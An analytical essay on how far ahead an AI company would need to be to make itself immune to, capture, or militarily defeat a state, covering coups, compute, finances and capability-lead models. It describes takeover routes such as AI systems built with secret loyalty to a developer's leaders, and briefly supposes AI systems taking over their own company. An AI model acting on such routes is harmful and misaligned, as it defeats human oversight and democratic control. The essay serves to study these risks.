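# How Large a Capability Lead an AI Company Would Need to Overpower a State

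## What it would mean for a company to overpower a state

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, that builds AI systems at or near the highest current level of capability. Legally, these companies are ordinary businesses. The state in which they operate can tax them, search their offices, take them to court and close them down, and if they refuse to comply it can send police or, as a last resort, soldiers. Researchers who study the long-term risks of AI have asked for more than a decade whether such a company could get so far ahead in AI that these powers would no longer work against it. The answer depends on how large the lead is, whom it is over, and what counts as overpowering the state. People who disagree about how large a lead is needed sometimes have different outcomes in mind.

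The worry starts from a few features of the technology. A developer can run as many copies of a finished model at once as its compute allows, compute being the processing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, used to build and run AI systems. A company with a model as good as a human expert would therefore have a workforce of experts. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) estimates that the largest AI company could run between one million and ten billion copies by 2030, if AI by then does as much with a given amount of computation as a human brain. The range is so wide because estimates of how much computation a brain performs differ by a factor of ten thousand. Under automated AI research, AI systems do most or all of the work of making better AI systems, so the supply of human researchers no longer limits progress. *The three main doctrines on the future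 of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a school of thought whose adherents expect even a small lead to become insurmountable once AI research is automated.

In early 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of War were in a dispute over the use of the company's models for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Commenting on the dispute, the technology analyst Ben Thompson called it obvious that current models did not yet rival the US military. Noah Smith, who quotes Thompson in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, pointed out that the designation, if rigorously enforced, could cut the company off from Nvidia, Microsoft and Google and perhaps put it out of business, without any use of military force. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *The AI Balance of Power*, took the episode as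 evidence that the balance of power between AI firms and the state is unpredictable.

### The monopoly on force

The usual starting point for defining a state is *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), in which the German sociologist Max Weber described it as a human community that successfully claims "the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" in a given territory. Gangs and companies' armed guards also use force, but by "legitimate" Weber meant that others have a right to use force only as far as the state permits it, and that people by and large accept this (he glossed the word as "considered to be legitimate"). So a company with its own guards is no rival to the state as long as the state permits them, and a gang that shoots at the police does not end the state either. The monopoly ends when the state forbids something and can no longer enforce the prohibition. States have not always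 held this monopoly. A fuller translation of *Politics as a Vocation* includes Weber's remark that in the past all sorts of institutions, beginning with the kinship group, used force as a matter of course.

Writers on AI tend to work with a simpler version. Smith argues that if a private militia can defeat the state militarily, the state can no longer make laws or protect anyone. That is true, but it leaves out legitimacy. Weber argued that to keep ruling, rulers need officials and soldiers who obey, partly because they believe the rule is legitimate and partly for pay and honour. Rulers also need control of the material means with which those people work. In his account, the modern state arose when monarchs took the means of administration, warfare and finance from people who had owned them in their own right. A company whose models ran the tax office and the army's drones would return some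 of those means to private ownership. A state could therefore lose its monopoly without losing a battle, if its staff stopped obeying it or somebody else controlled their tools.

### Having an advantage and using it

Decisive strategic advantage is the other term that recurs in this debate. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) defined it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". He separately asked whether a project with that advantage would use it to suppress its competitors and form a singleton, his word for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

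The standard illustration is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. In Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Ben Walker's summary of Bostrom's chapter notes that the mathematician John von Neumann and, at times, the philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured a preventive war against the Soviet Union. The United States did not start one. Leaders weigh possible losses more heavily than possible gains, coalitions can split over a risky venture, and a war would have killed an enormous number of people. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* quotes President Eisenhower's objection that there were not enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets.

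It is unclear whether the United States had this advantage, and hard to verify because the country never tried to use it. One commenter on *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, objected that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory and industry in 1941 and 1942, and might have responded to the loss of a few cities by overrunning the rest of Europe. Katja Grace made a point more relevant to companies, which is that even if the country could have dominated the world, no small group inside it could easily have done so. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as Bostrom notes, but its physicists answered to the army, which answered to an elected government.

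Executives likewise control a company's lead only as long as the people who do the work cooperate. Davidson and colleagues think AI could weaken this check, because once AI systems do the research, a few executives could direct them without anyone else's cooperation.

Pimpale objects to Bostrom's separation of capability from the will to use it. He argues that a course of action an actor would never take, even in retaliation, can hardly count as an advantage, so he includes "plausible political will" in his own definition. His objection is reasonable for forecasting what a given company will do, since a company whose executives want their customers and families to survive cannot make much use of a weapon that kills nearly everyone. But the separation is worth keeping for the question of how large a lead is enough, because a government deciding how to treat a frontier developer cannot rely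 on the present intentions of its chief executive, who may change his mind or lose his job.

### Three grades of overpowering

To overpower a state, in the sense that matters here, is to reach a position in which the state can no longer impose its decisions on the company by force. At least three different outcomes fit that description:

- Immunity: the state tries to enforce its decisions against the company and fails. The government stays in office and goes on governing everyone else.
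- Capture: the company, or the people who run it, take control of the government. The army remains intact and now takes its orders from them.
- Military defeat: the company beats the state's armed forces outright.

Immunity can rest on deterrence. Smith gives the example of a private owner of a single nuclear bomb, who could not defeat the US military but could destroy a city of his choice before the military stopped him. Pimpale distinguishes capabilities that work when everybody knows about them, like a nuclear arsenal, from those that work only in secret, like a hidden drone swarm, and thinks that usually only states can hold the public kind. A company would have to reveal its deterrent for it to deter anyone, but revealing it before it was finished would invite a raid.

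A company can also be immune because the state depends on it. Ajeya Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence's *Could a company overpower nations*, describes a company whose AI is so far ahead that neither human institutions nor any other AI can defend against it. The police and the military would then have to rely on that company for protection, including protection from its own systems. The lead that matters here is the one over rival developers, because a government that can buy something nearly as good elsewhere does not depend on any one company. The lead also has to last, because the company must be immune every day to search warrants, arrests, frozen accounts and power cuts, the tools that sceptics mainly expect would stop a company takeover.

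Wealth alone would probably not be enough. Davidson and colleagues mention, without judging how plausible it is, that a company with a monopoly on advanced AI might grow faster than the rest of the economy until it owned most of the country's resources and had become the de facto government, all without breaking a law. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had argued in the 2014 discussion that the state would more likely confiscate the assets of such a dominant firm. The company could grow this way only if the government could not stop it or chose not to. It would also have to grow far larger than any existing company, since none today earns as much as 1% of world output, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*.

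Capture requires a lead over a different group, the political opponents, auditors and security services who might notice or resist. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes one route, secret loyalty, in which a developer builds systems that appear to serve the government but actually serve the developer's leaders. Davidson and colleagues expect such loyalties to be hardest to detect when the developer is technically far ahead of the bodies that inspect its work. Cotra compares the result to a government run by foreign double agents. Capture has a large advantage over the other two outcomes because, following Weber's definition, whoever holds the offices inherits the legitimacy, and civil servants, judges and soldiers go on obeying out of habit and law.

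Defeating a state militarily seems to be the hardest way to overpower it. The company would need weapon designs and enough finished weapons before the state noticed, and winning would not by itself make people obey. But a widely hated company with superb engineers might find it easier to beat an army than to win over an electorate or a parliament.

### Fighting a state and capturing it

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, drew this distinction when he reviewed one of his earlier arguments about technological leads. A critic had granted that a major power might pull far enough ahead of the others to win a war, but doubted that a corporation could. Kokotajlo suspected that they had been discussing different scenarios. He was imagining a corporation that takes over the US government through technology-enhanced lobbying and activism, and perhaps some "skullduggery", rather than one that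 fights a war against it. He observed that small entities often gain control of large ones. He usually also imagined that the company's own AI systems had taken over the company first.

Coups show most clearly that a group can take over a government with a tiny fraction of the force needed to beat its army. Davidson and colleagues cite 150 soldiers who overthrew President Léon M'ba of Gabon, 60 who deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten who carried out Ghana's 1981 coup. These groups succeeded without defeating an army because the rest of the armed forces did not intervene. The possible reasons Davidson and colleagues list for this have little to do with firepower: fear of bloodshed, intimidation of key people, political pressure, real or apparent popular support, confusion about what was happening until it was too late, and inertia.

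In February 1964 (not 1963, as Davidson and colleagues have it), plotters in Gabon captured the government but could not keep it. France, a stronger state, backed the government they had overthrown, and French troops put President M'ba back in office within days.

Such cases are only partly comparable to an AI company. Unlike a company's engineers, the plotters were soldiers with weapons, uniforms and a place in the chain of command, so other units could take them for the new authorities. The three countries had also been independent for only a few years or decades, whereas mature democracies rarely see even an attempted military coup. Davidson and colleagues attribute this to soldiers who are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too. Three successes also don't show how often groups of this size fail. The comparison would become much closer if armies consisted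 largely of autonomous systems. Whoever controlled enough of those systems would not have to win over any soldiers, and could use them to keep other units from intervening.

### World domination, and the choice of target

World domination is a higher bar than any of the three grades, because a company that had captured or beaten one state would still face all the others. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* suggests that domination may require safety from every existing and future attack, which is much harder to achieve than the power to destroy. According to the essay *Will there be an AI hegemon*, would-be hegemons such as Napoleon's France often did well at first but typically failed once their expansion slowed and the threatened states had time to form coalitions. An estimate of the lead required for a decisive strategic advantage is therefore at best an upper limit on the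 lead required against a single state. However, Davidson and colleagues warn that a successful coup in the country at the frontier of AI, currently the United States, could give its leaders the means to dominate everyone else.

The lead required also depends on the state. A lead that would be useless against a great power might be enough to overpower a small state with a few thousand soldiers and no AI industry, though such a state may have a protector, as Gabon did. A middle power has a competent army and police force, but it may buy its AI from foreign companies whose chips, staff and bank accounts are abroad, beyond the reach of its police. That makes immunity easier to achieve, but perhaps makes capture harder, since a foreign company has fewer political allies in the country.

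A nuclear superpower is the hardest target. According to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, the United States divides its arsenal among land-based missiles, bombers and submarines, the submarines are extremely difficult to find, and nobody can hack the weapons directly because they are not connected to a network. The commentary acknowledges that advanced AI might instead attack the systems that transmit launch orders. These obstacles make the state harder to defeat militarily but protect it much less against capture, because a company that took control of the government would also gain its authority over the arsenal.

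## Why a state would defeat an AI company today

The United States could shut down any of its AI companies this month if it chose to, and hardly anyone who writes about the subject disputes it. Sceptics conclude that a lead in AI is a commercial matter and no threat to the state. Their argument has five premises, which they rarely state separately:

1. The state has far more organised force than any company.
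2. The company's staff, data centres, chips and power supply lie within the state's reach.
3. Nobody can build a rival force without the state seeing it.
4. The state would act against a company that tried.
5. AI does not change the first three premises enough to matter.

The first four premises also explain why an oil company or a bank would lose to the state. Only the last premise is about AI, so the argument's implications for future companies depend on it. The figures below are for the United States, where Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are based. The premises about force and reach are weaker for a smaller country.

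### Soldiers and money

The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) puts the authorised strength of the US armed forces for fiscal year 2026 at 1,302,800 people on active duty and another 764,900 in the reserves and the National Guard. The department's $1,009.1 billion budget for the year pays for 31 active Army brigade combat teams, 287 ships and about 3,600 active Air Force aircraft, among other things. These figures exclude the police and the FBI. For 2027 the administration has asked for $1,450 billion, although $350 billion of this depends on a bill that Congress had not passed when the department published the request.

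OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report that Tetley (2026) summarised. Even at that size, there would be more than 160 active-duty service members for every employee.

The financial gap is also wide. Anthropic's accounts became public in October 2026, when it filed a prospectus for its first public sale of shares. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that revenue figure for the first half of the year. The Department of War's budget comes to the same amount every six days. Nolan also reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year. Almost all of it came from accounting charges linked to the company's rising valuation, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* puts the operating loss at only $693 million. Anthropic had about $131 billion on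 hand, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which would pay for the US armed forces for less than seven weeks. The company has also committed roughly $800 billion to compute.

The financial part of this comparison will probably go out of date first. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times its revenue in the first half of 2025. Another year of growth at that rate would bring it to about $230 billion per half-year, almost half of what the US armed forces cost in six months. That projection is based on a single year of growth, and Mowshowitz notes that growth slowed in the third quarter.

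To build an army, even a rich company would need weapons, trained people, a chain of command and a government that let it assemble them. Smith points out in Noahpinion that Americans may own guns but not a tank with a working main gun. The company would also have to buy its weapons from manufacturers whose main customer is the government it meant to resist.

Against most other states, the financial comparison is closer. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations quotes OpenAI researchers who thought it plausible, in February 2026, that private spending on advanced AI exceeds the military research budgets of nearly every country. That spending is spread across a whole industry, and research is a small part of military spending, so this does not make any one company a match for a medium-sized country. Segal also warns that technology companies could cut weaker states off from data, compute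 or models in a dispute over taxes or regulation. A company could do that without soldiers, but pressuring a government is far short of overpowering it.

### People, buildings and electricity

A frontier developer depends on a lot of equipment that it cannot move. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, ranks sites by the electrical power their computing hardware can draw. In November 2026, Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site ranked first at about 1,037 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene had about 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

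These figures are estimates of capacity, and a site does not always run at full power. Epoch AI's estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, which would put New Carlisle between 740 and 1,450 megawatts. Cooling adds perhaps another 20% at peak. The argument holds even at the bottom of that range, where a site would still need nearly as much electricity as San Diego.

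A company cannot hide such a site or run it for long after the state cuts off its power. The state could do this without soldiers, since a court order to the utility company would normally be enough. A site with its own generators would still need fuel.

Moving abroad beforehand would also be difficult. The Council on Foreign Relations puts the US share of the world's installed AI computing power at about 75% in May 2025 and China's at 15%, which leaves only about a tenth elsewhere. A company that fled to China would still face a powerful state.

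The model is much easier to move than the data centres, because a finished model is a set of files that somebody could copy to another country before the police arrived. But the files do nothing until they run on chips. A company that escaped with its model but lost its data centres would still have the model's expertise, though it could no longer run most of the copies that had been doing its work.

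The company's income and leaders are just as exposed. Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express, so a government with influence over those firms could do serious damage without interfering with a data centre. Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as leaving the founders largely in control through a special class of shares, as long as enough of them stay. On that reading, the police could disrupt the company's leadership by arresting a few people.

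### Building a force in secret

A private army needs recruits, weapons and somewhere to train, all of which create witnesses. Even data centres, which have an innocent purpose, are hard to conceal. Epoch AI finds them through company announcements, building permits and satellite images sold commercially, and sometimes through drone or thermal images. It often works out their power from the visible cooling equipment. A government can do the same and also has search warrants, informants and its own satellites.

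The method is weaker for data centres below 100 megawatts, which are harder to find. Epoch AI acknowledges that together they can consume a significant amount of power. The method is also weaker for identifying what a data centre is used for, because a large one looks the same from above whether its models are answering customers' questions, designing weapons or doing both. An AI company, unlike a militia, has a strong commercial reason to own everything it would need for the first stage of preparation.

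The third premise is therefore much stronger for weapons than for plans. A company that wanted physical force of its own would eventually have to order parts, run factories and test its weapons. Each step would raise the chance that an inspector noticed or an employee talked, though how well governments read such signs is a separate question. The company could still do a great deal of research before it had to take any of these steps.

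### Whether the state would act

Ben Thompson, whom Smith quotes in Noahpinion, compares AI to nuclear weapons. If a private company had developed nuclear weapons and then tried to dictate terms to the US military, the government would have had every incentive to destroy that company. Thompson argues that if AI becomes as powerful, a developer can either accept a subordinate position or expect the government to destroy the company or remove its chief executive. Smith thinks any state, democratic or not, would act the same way, and he expects governments to try to seize control of frontier AI as soon as it looks likely to become a weapon of mass destruction. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 shows that a government will coerce a developer over much less than an attempted coup.

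The state would also have the better claim to obedience. The Strategist's *Pentagon–Anthropic brawl demands rethink of AI industry* argues that a state has a legitimacy that companies as we know them cannot have, because it exists to serve all its people and, in a democracy, is accountable to them. Some executives seem to accept this. The article reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has long thought it might be better if building human-level AI were a government project. In an open confrontation, the state's legitimacy would give judges, officers and many of the company's own employees a reason to side with the government.

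These motives make it likely that a government which understood the threat would want to stop it, but governments often hesitate to do what they want, especially when acting has serious drawbacks. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the US military was using Anthropic's model Claude to support operations in Iran even as the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. The government could break with Anthropic because it had an alternative, and it turned to OpenAI.

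That alternative exists only because the leading developers have similar capabilities. Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence, calls ChatGPT and Claude "fairly interchangeable" and says Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. So the state is ready to act partly because developers compete, and it would be less ready if it came to depend on a single company.

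### What AI can do in late 2026

The remaining premise is that AI does not shift the balance of power enough for a company to defeat a state. Three kinds of test, which measure different skills, provide evidence about this.

METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in a skilled human's working time, that the model completes half the time. The tasks are mostly in software. The best models of 2026 have reached 16 hours, and METR considers higher values unreliable with its current set of tasks. AI can therefore do about two working days of some kinds of expert computer work without help, but these results don't establish how much further the best models could go. A model that fails half the time on a task is also a poor basis for a plan that can only be tried once.

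The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. A long attack is a better test than a single step because the attacker has to find a way in, move from machine to machine and recover from mistakes. But a model that completed every step would only have shown that it can break into that network. A real government can disconnect its machines, restore them from backups and send people to the building the attack came from. Defenders also use AI, and Cotra notes in Planned Obsolescence that developers already have to rely on it to find and patch vulnerabilities as fast as other AI systems discover them.

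The laboratory evidence favours the sceptics. In a randomised trial, researchers found no statistically significant benefit for novices who had access to AI models from mid-2025 for practical biology work, compared with novices who had none. This is a reason not to assume that good answers from a model lead to competent laboratory work. However, it is weak evidence about a frontier developer, which would have newer models and could hire experts. The trial may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

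These tests cover working alone on software, breaking into networks and advising beginners in a laboratory, but they don't measure military power. Overpowering a state would require some combination of mass production, logistics, deception and political support, and nobody has a benchmark for that. The best reason to think a state would defeat an AI company in late 2026 is that today's AI systems work on computers. To get anything done in the physical world, a company still needs people, factories and permits, all of which the state can reach.

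AI also strengthens the state. In its 2027 request, the Department of War asks for $58.5 billion for AI and the networks that connect its forces. It would spend $46.0 billion of this over several years on computing infrastructure that it calls a "sovereign AI Arsenal". It asks for another $20.6 billion for defence against drones and $20.5 billion for cyberspace. The arsenal money is part of the $350 billion that needs a further bill, so the department may not receive all of it. The department could also buy chips more easily than expertise, since the ability to develop new models resides mainly in the frontier companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

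It is unclear how long states will keep this advantage. Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's core business plan to be "closing the loop", meaning that AI systems improve their own successors, and reads the prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it does this. If the plan works, test results from 2026 will be a poor guide to later systems.

### Christiano on states and corporations

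Someone could give up the fifth premise and still doubt that a company would benefit. Paul Christiano took roughly this position in an online exchange with Daniel Kokotajlo, who had argued that an AI project might pull decisively ahead by keeping its discoveries to itself. Christiano, the critic mentioned above, granted that a major power could win a war this way but doubted that a corporation could. He expected that a major power would need less time to do so as progress accelerated.

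One of Christiano's reasons was compute. A project with more compute than everybody else combined would already account for a large fraction of the world's spending, and he would call it a "coalition of states" rather than a project. A project might also have more compute than any other single project but only a small fraction of the world's total. Christiano thought that if economies of scale made this smaller lead enough, there must be a gigantic market failure that somebody should explain, though he did not rule this out. Kokotajlo replied that he had meant the smaller lead and was unsure whether it implied such a failure.

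His other main reason was that a company depends on trade. It needs chips, energy and other physical capital from the rest of the economy, and it pays for them by selling something. If it stops selling to keep its innovations secret, it has less money than its competitors, buys less compute and falls behind. Kokotajlo pointed out that AI projects often survive for years on money from investors or a rich parent company. But he came to accept that this would be harder if AI made the economy grow very fast, because whoever could afford to fund the leading project one year might be poor by comparison a few years later.

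He also noticed that governments do not have this problem, because a state can tax the whole growing economy and put the money into a project that never sells anything. This supports Christiano's distinction, since the power to tax is an advantage other than soldiers that states have over companies.

The argument about trade looks weaker now than it did then. Wei Dai, another participant in the exchange, observed that a company can sell the use of a technology without revealing how it works, and frontier developers do this. Anthropic's customers, for example, mostly pay according to how much they use its models, as Financial Express reports. A developer could also sell access to a good model while keeping a better one for itself, as long as its rivals were not selling something equally good.

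Christiano thought that a company with such productive technology could take over the world just by selling products. Kokotajlo doubted it, because at some point the company would attract too much attention and a government would nationalise or tax it, or competitors would copy it. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* rates a single company as less likely than a country to outgrow the rest of the world, but still calls it "strikingly plausible". Growth on that scale would take years, and the government could see it happening.

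Another participant questioned arguments that treat a company's lead like a country's. A country thirty years ahead of the world is very different from a country that contains one company thirty years ahead. The participant asked whether a company sent thirty years back in time could dominate the world, or make its host country do so. A present-day chip design company sent back to 1996 would know things that nobody else knew, but the machines that make its chips would not exist, its suppliers would be decades behind, and the police could arrest its entire staff. The comparison understates an AI company's advantage in one respect. Unlike the chip company, a company with sufficiently good AI could add AI engineers at will and use them to develop the missing machines and suppliers.

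So Christiano's distinction holds as long as a company has to buy most of what it needs from an economy it does not control. It also applies more to defeating a state than to capturing one, because a company that captured a major power would gain the taxes and army it lacks.

### Which premises depend on weak AI

However capable the company's AI is, the state starts with the advantage in organised force, because no model gives a company a million soldiers on the day it is finished. But this advantage gives little protection against capture, and it would shrink if the army came to rely on autonomous weapons that ran on the company's software.

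The company's physical exposure is the most durable of the five. Better AI will probably need more chips and electricity, at least at first. Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, the largest site by planned capacity that Epoch AI tracks, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028, more than twice the capacity of New Carlisle today. The state will still be able to reach these buildings, however capable the models inside them become. But shutting them down may do more damage if hospitals, banks and the armed forces can't work without them.

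Nobody can secretly build the factories and large data centres for a rival force, however capable AI becomes. Nobody can hide the research, planning and software either while AI is as weak as it is today, because a secret project of any size needs many human experts, any of whom might report it. A company whose AI did the experts' work could keep the number of people who knew very small.

Greater AI capability could make a state either more or less likely to act against the company. More powerful AI gives a government a stronger reason to intervene, but it also makes the government more dependent on the company and may make the company better at persuading officials that nothing is wrong. A state would probably act today, but its intervention is not certain at any level of capability.

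The sceptical argument depends on the claim that AI makes no important difference, which is true only while AI is weak. A company might one day have very many fast copies of an AI that is far better than the best human experts in nearly every field. A sceptic who grants this can still argue that the state could cut off the company's electricity, but the size of the state's army will no longer settle the matter.

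## How to measure a capability lead

In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that rivalled the best American ones on several prominent tests. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) presents this as an example of how quickly an American lead can shrink. But the blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that none of the 35 tests Moonshot reported measured cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a measurement of those capabilities from October, when the best downloadable model, the Chinese GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the frontier, still within Amodei's range.

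A lead of "six months" is hard to interpret without knowing which capability it refers to, who is behind, and how the months were counted. Daniel Kokotajlo once argued that a fairly short lead could be decisive, but later found that he had made a mistake in how he counted the time.

### Time and ideas

A clock-time lead is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current level. An ideas lead is the discoveries, such as better training methods, that the leader has and the follower lacks. Dividing the number of these discoveries by the number the follower gains per year gives the clock-time lead in years.

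*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) responds to people who expected AI progress to be gradual and spread over many companies and countries, so that nobody could dominate the rest. Kokotajlo accepted Paul Christiano's view that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He also believed that a great power with a 30-year technological lead in the industrial era could have taken over the world, though some of his readers disputed this. He reasoned that if progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then. Technology projects quite often have leads of that length.

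Kokotajlo used a simple model to show that, contrary to the usual objection, one project could pull ahead of the world without innovating faster than everybody else combined. In the model, each project discovers ideas and either hoards or shares them, and it can use its own hoard plus everything that anyone has shared. The project with the largest hoard can therefore use more ideas than any other project, even if the others together discover many more. If having more ideas also speeds up research, its lead in ideas will keep growing.

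The project would have to keep its hoard secret for this to work. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase only slightly while research became 10 to 100 times faster, because leaks and spying depend on people and institutions that AI would not speed up as much. He gave the example of the Soviet Union, which had spies in the Manhattan Project but still needed four more years to build its own bomb.

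### Why clock-time leads shrink

Kokotajlo mistakenly treated a lead in hoarded ideas as a lead in clock time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a follower gains 30 ideas a year and the leader has hoarded 90 ideas that the follower lacks. The follower is three years behind. If AI then raises everyone's pace to 300 ideas a year, the follower can make up the same 90 ideas in less than four months.

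| Ideas lead | Clock-time lead at 30 ideas a year | Clock-time lead at 300 ideas a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90 ideas | 3 years | 0.3 years |
| 900 ideas | 30 years | 3 years |

Suppose also that a lead of 900 ideas is decisive. That lead used to equal 30 years of progress and now equals 3, so Kokotajlo was right that the required lead gets shorter. But the company's existing lead gets shorter by the same factor. The company still has only 90 of the 900 ideas it needs, so its hoard still has to grow tenfold. Kokotajlo concluded that maintaining a 3-year lead throughout such an acceleration would be almost as hard as turning a 3-year lead into a 30-year lead during the 20th century, unless the leader produced much of the progress itself.

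The example assumes that faster research doesn't change the number of ideas required. When a reader asked whether the ability to dominate should depend on ideas instead of clock time, Kokotajlo agreed that this might be a better model. He thought one could test it by checking whether the number of years needed for a decisive lead had fallen proportionally as discovery sped up. He had no such data, and it's hard to see how anyone would count ideas, let alone weigh a minor improvement against a major one.

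### Hoarding everything or sharing most of it

How the lead changes after that depends on how much the projects share. Suppose they share nothing, each doubles its stock of ideas every year, and the leader has 200 ideas to the follower's 100. The follower stays one year behind, but the lead in ideas grows from 100 to 800 in three years. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first.

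Now suppose that 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research that its rivals can also use. In Kokotajlo's comparison, most of the acceleration then comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. As an invented example, suppose both companies gain 270 public ideas a year, while the leader discovers another 30 itself and its rival another 25. If the leader starts 90 ideas ahead, it will be 110 ahead after four years. The rival would take about four and a half months to gain 110 ideas, whereas 90 ideas were worth three years before research accelerated.

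AI research lies somewhere between these cases. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how a leader's ideas reach its competitors. Researchers talk to each other and change jobs, and a competitor can often reconstruct a method from public hints once it knows the method works. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several other developers produced their own within months.

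Competitors can also train their models on the outputs of a better one, which people in the industry loosely call distillation. Epoch AI guesses that this could make up for part of a tenfold disadvantage in compute, but probably not all of it. Distillation works only while the leader lets others use its best model, so a company that kept that model to itself would cut off one of the main ways for its rivals to catch up, and also hide how it built the model.

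A follower also needs time to use what it has learned. In an example from Epoch AI, a company that knows exactly what to do might still need three months for a new training run. One of Kokotajlo's readers argued that 30 years was plenty of time to learn to use stolen industrial technology, but 0.3 years might be too short for a team to master a stolen codebase. Another reader replied that AI would probably speed up this learning too.

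These delays favour the leader. Kokotajlo also assumes that spying will not keep pace with research, which would help the leader too. He thinks both factors make a decisive lead more likely than in earlier periods of rapid change, but he is unsure whether they are enough to offset the automatic shrinkage. The leader would be in a much stronger position if its own AI systems caused the acceleration by doing research that nobody else could use.

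### A company with 30% of the research

Kokotajlo withdrew his original argument but kept parts of it. He still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough if a company could maintain it through the acceleration, and that leads of this length are common. He also suggested that progress might be very unevenly distributed. He thought that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of several years of rapid progress would probably be enough to give a single corporation a decisive advantage.

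He did not derive the 30%, but the invented numbers give a rough idea of what it would require. At 300 ideas a year, a company that found 30% of them would add 90 a year to its hoard. Even if all its rivals published everything, it would need nine years to get from 90 ideas to 900. At 3,000 ideas a year, it would need about eleven months. A company that found only 10% would need three times as long in either case. The 30% guess is therefore much more plausible if progress is a hundred times faster than if it is ten times faster, unless the company's own research speeds up as its hoard grows. But a rival that found as many ideas and hid them would stop the lead from growing.

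Nobody publishes companies' shares of strategically relevant research. Their share of compute is probably the closest available measure, since AI companies use most of their compute for experiments. tbreak, citing the Financial Times and Epoch AI, reports that Google controls about 25% of the world's AI compute, more than any other company. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest owners together held 71% at the end of 2025.

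Google's 25% is close to Kokotajlo's figure, but Google also uses those chips for its search engine and cloud customers. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), frontier developers together still used less than half of the world's AI compute in May, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares may grow rapidly over the next few years. So if research is roughly proportional to compute, it is unlikely that any company was doing 30% of the relevant research in 2026. But a company with unusually good researchers, or with AI systems much better at research than its rivals', could have a larger share of the discoveries than of the chips.

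### The gaps in 2026

Most recent estimates of who is ahead use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. It weights hard tests more heavily than easy ones and can compare models that have not all been run on the same tests.

By this measure, leads over rival developers have become short. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top position for about a year from its March 2023 release, and that no later model has held it for much longer than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports 17 changes at the top since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. The median may understate companies' leads, because a company sometimes replaces its own model at the top. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 overtook OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160, according to ProPakistani. That gap is much too small to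 establish a leader, since the uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 Pro alone had been about 156 to 167 in May.

The gaps are longer between closed models, which only their developers can run and modify, and open models, which anyone can download. They are also longer between American and Chinese models. These two comparisons overlap because many of the best open models are Chinese.

| Who is behind whom | What was compared | Gap | Source |
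| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open models behind closed ones | Epoch's index, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open models behind closed ones | Cyber capabilities, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Open models behind closed ones | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Chinese models behind American ones | Epoch's index since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | Epoch AI |
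| Kimi K3 behind American models | Epoch's index, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3 behind American models | Artificial Analysis' index, July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months | scaling01 |

The two figures for Kimi K3 describe the same model at the same time. scaling01 trusts Epoch's index more because agent tasks and short coding problems make up more than half of the other index's weight.

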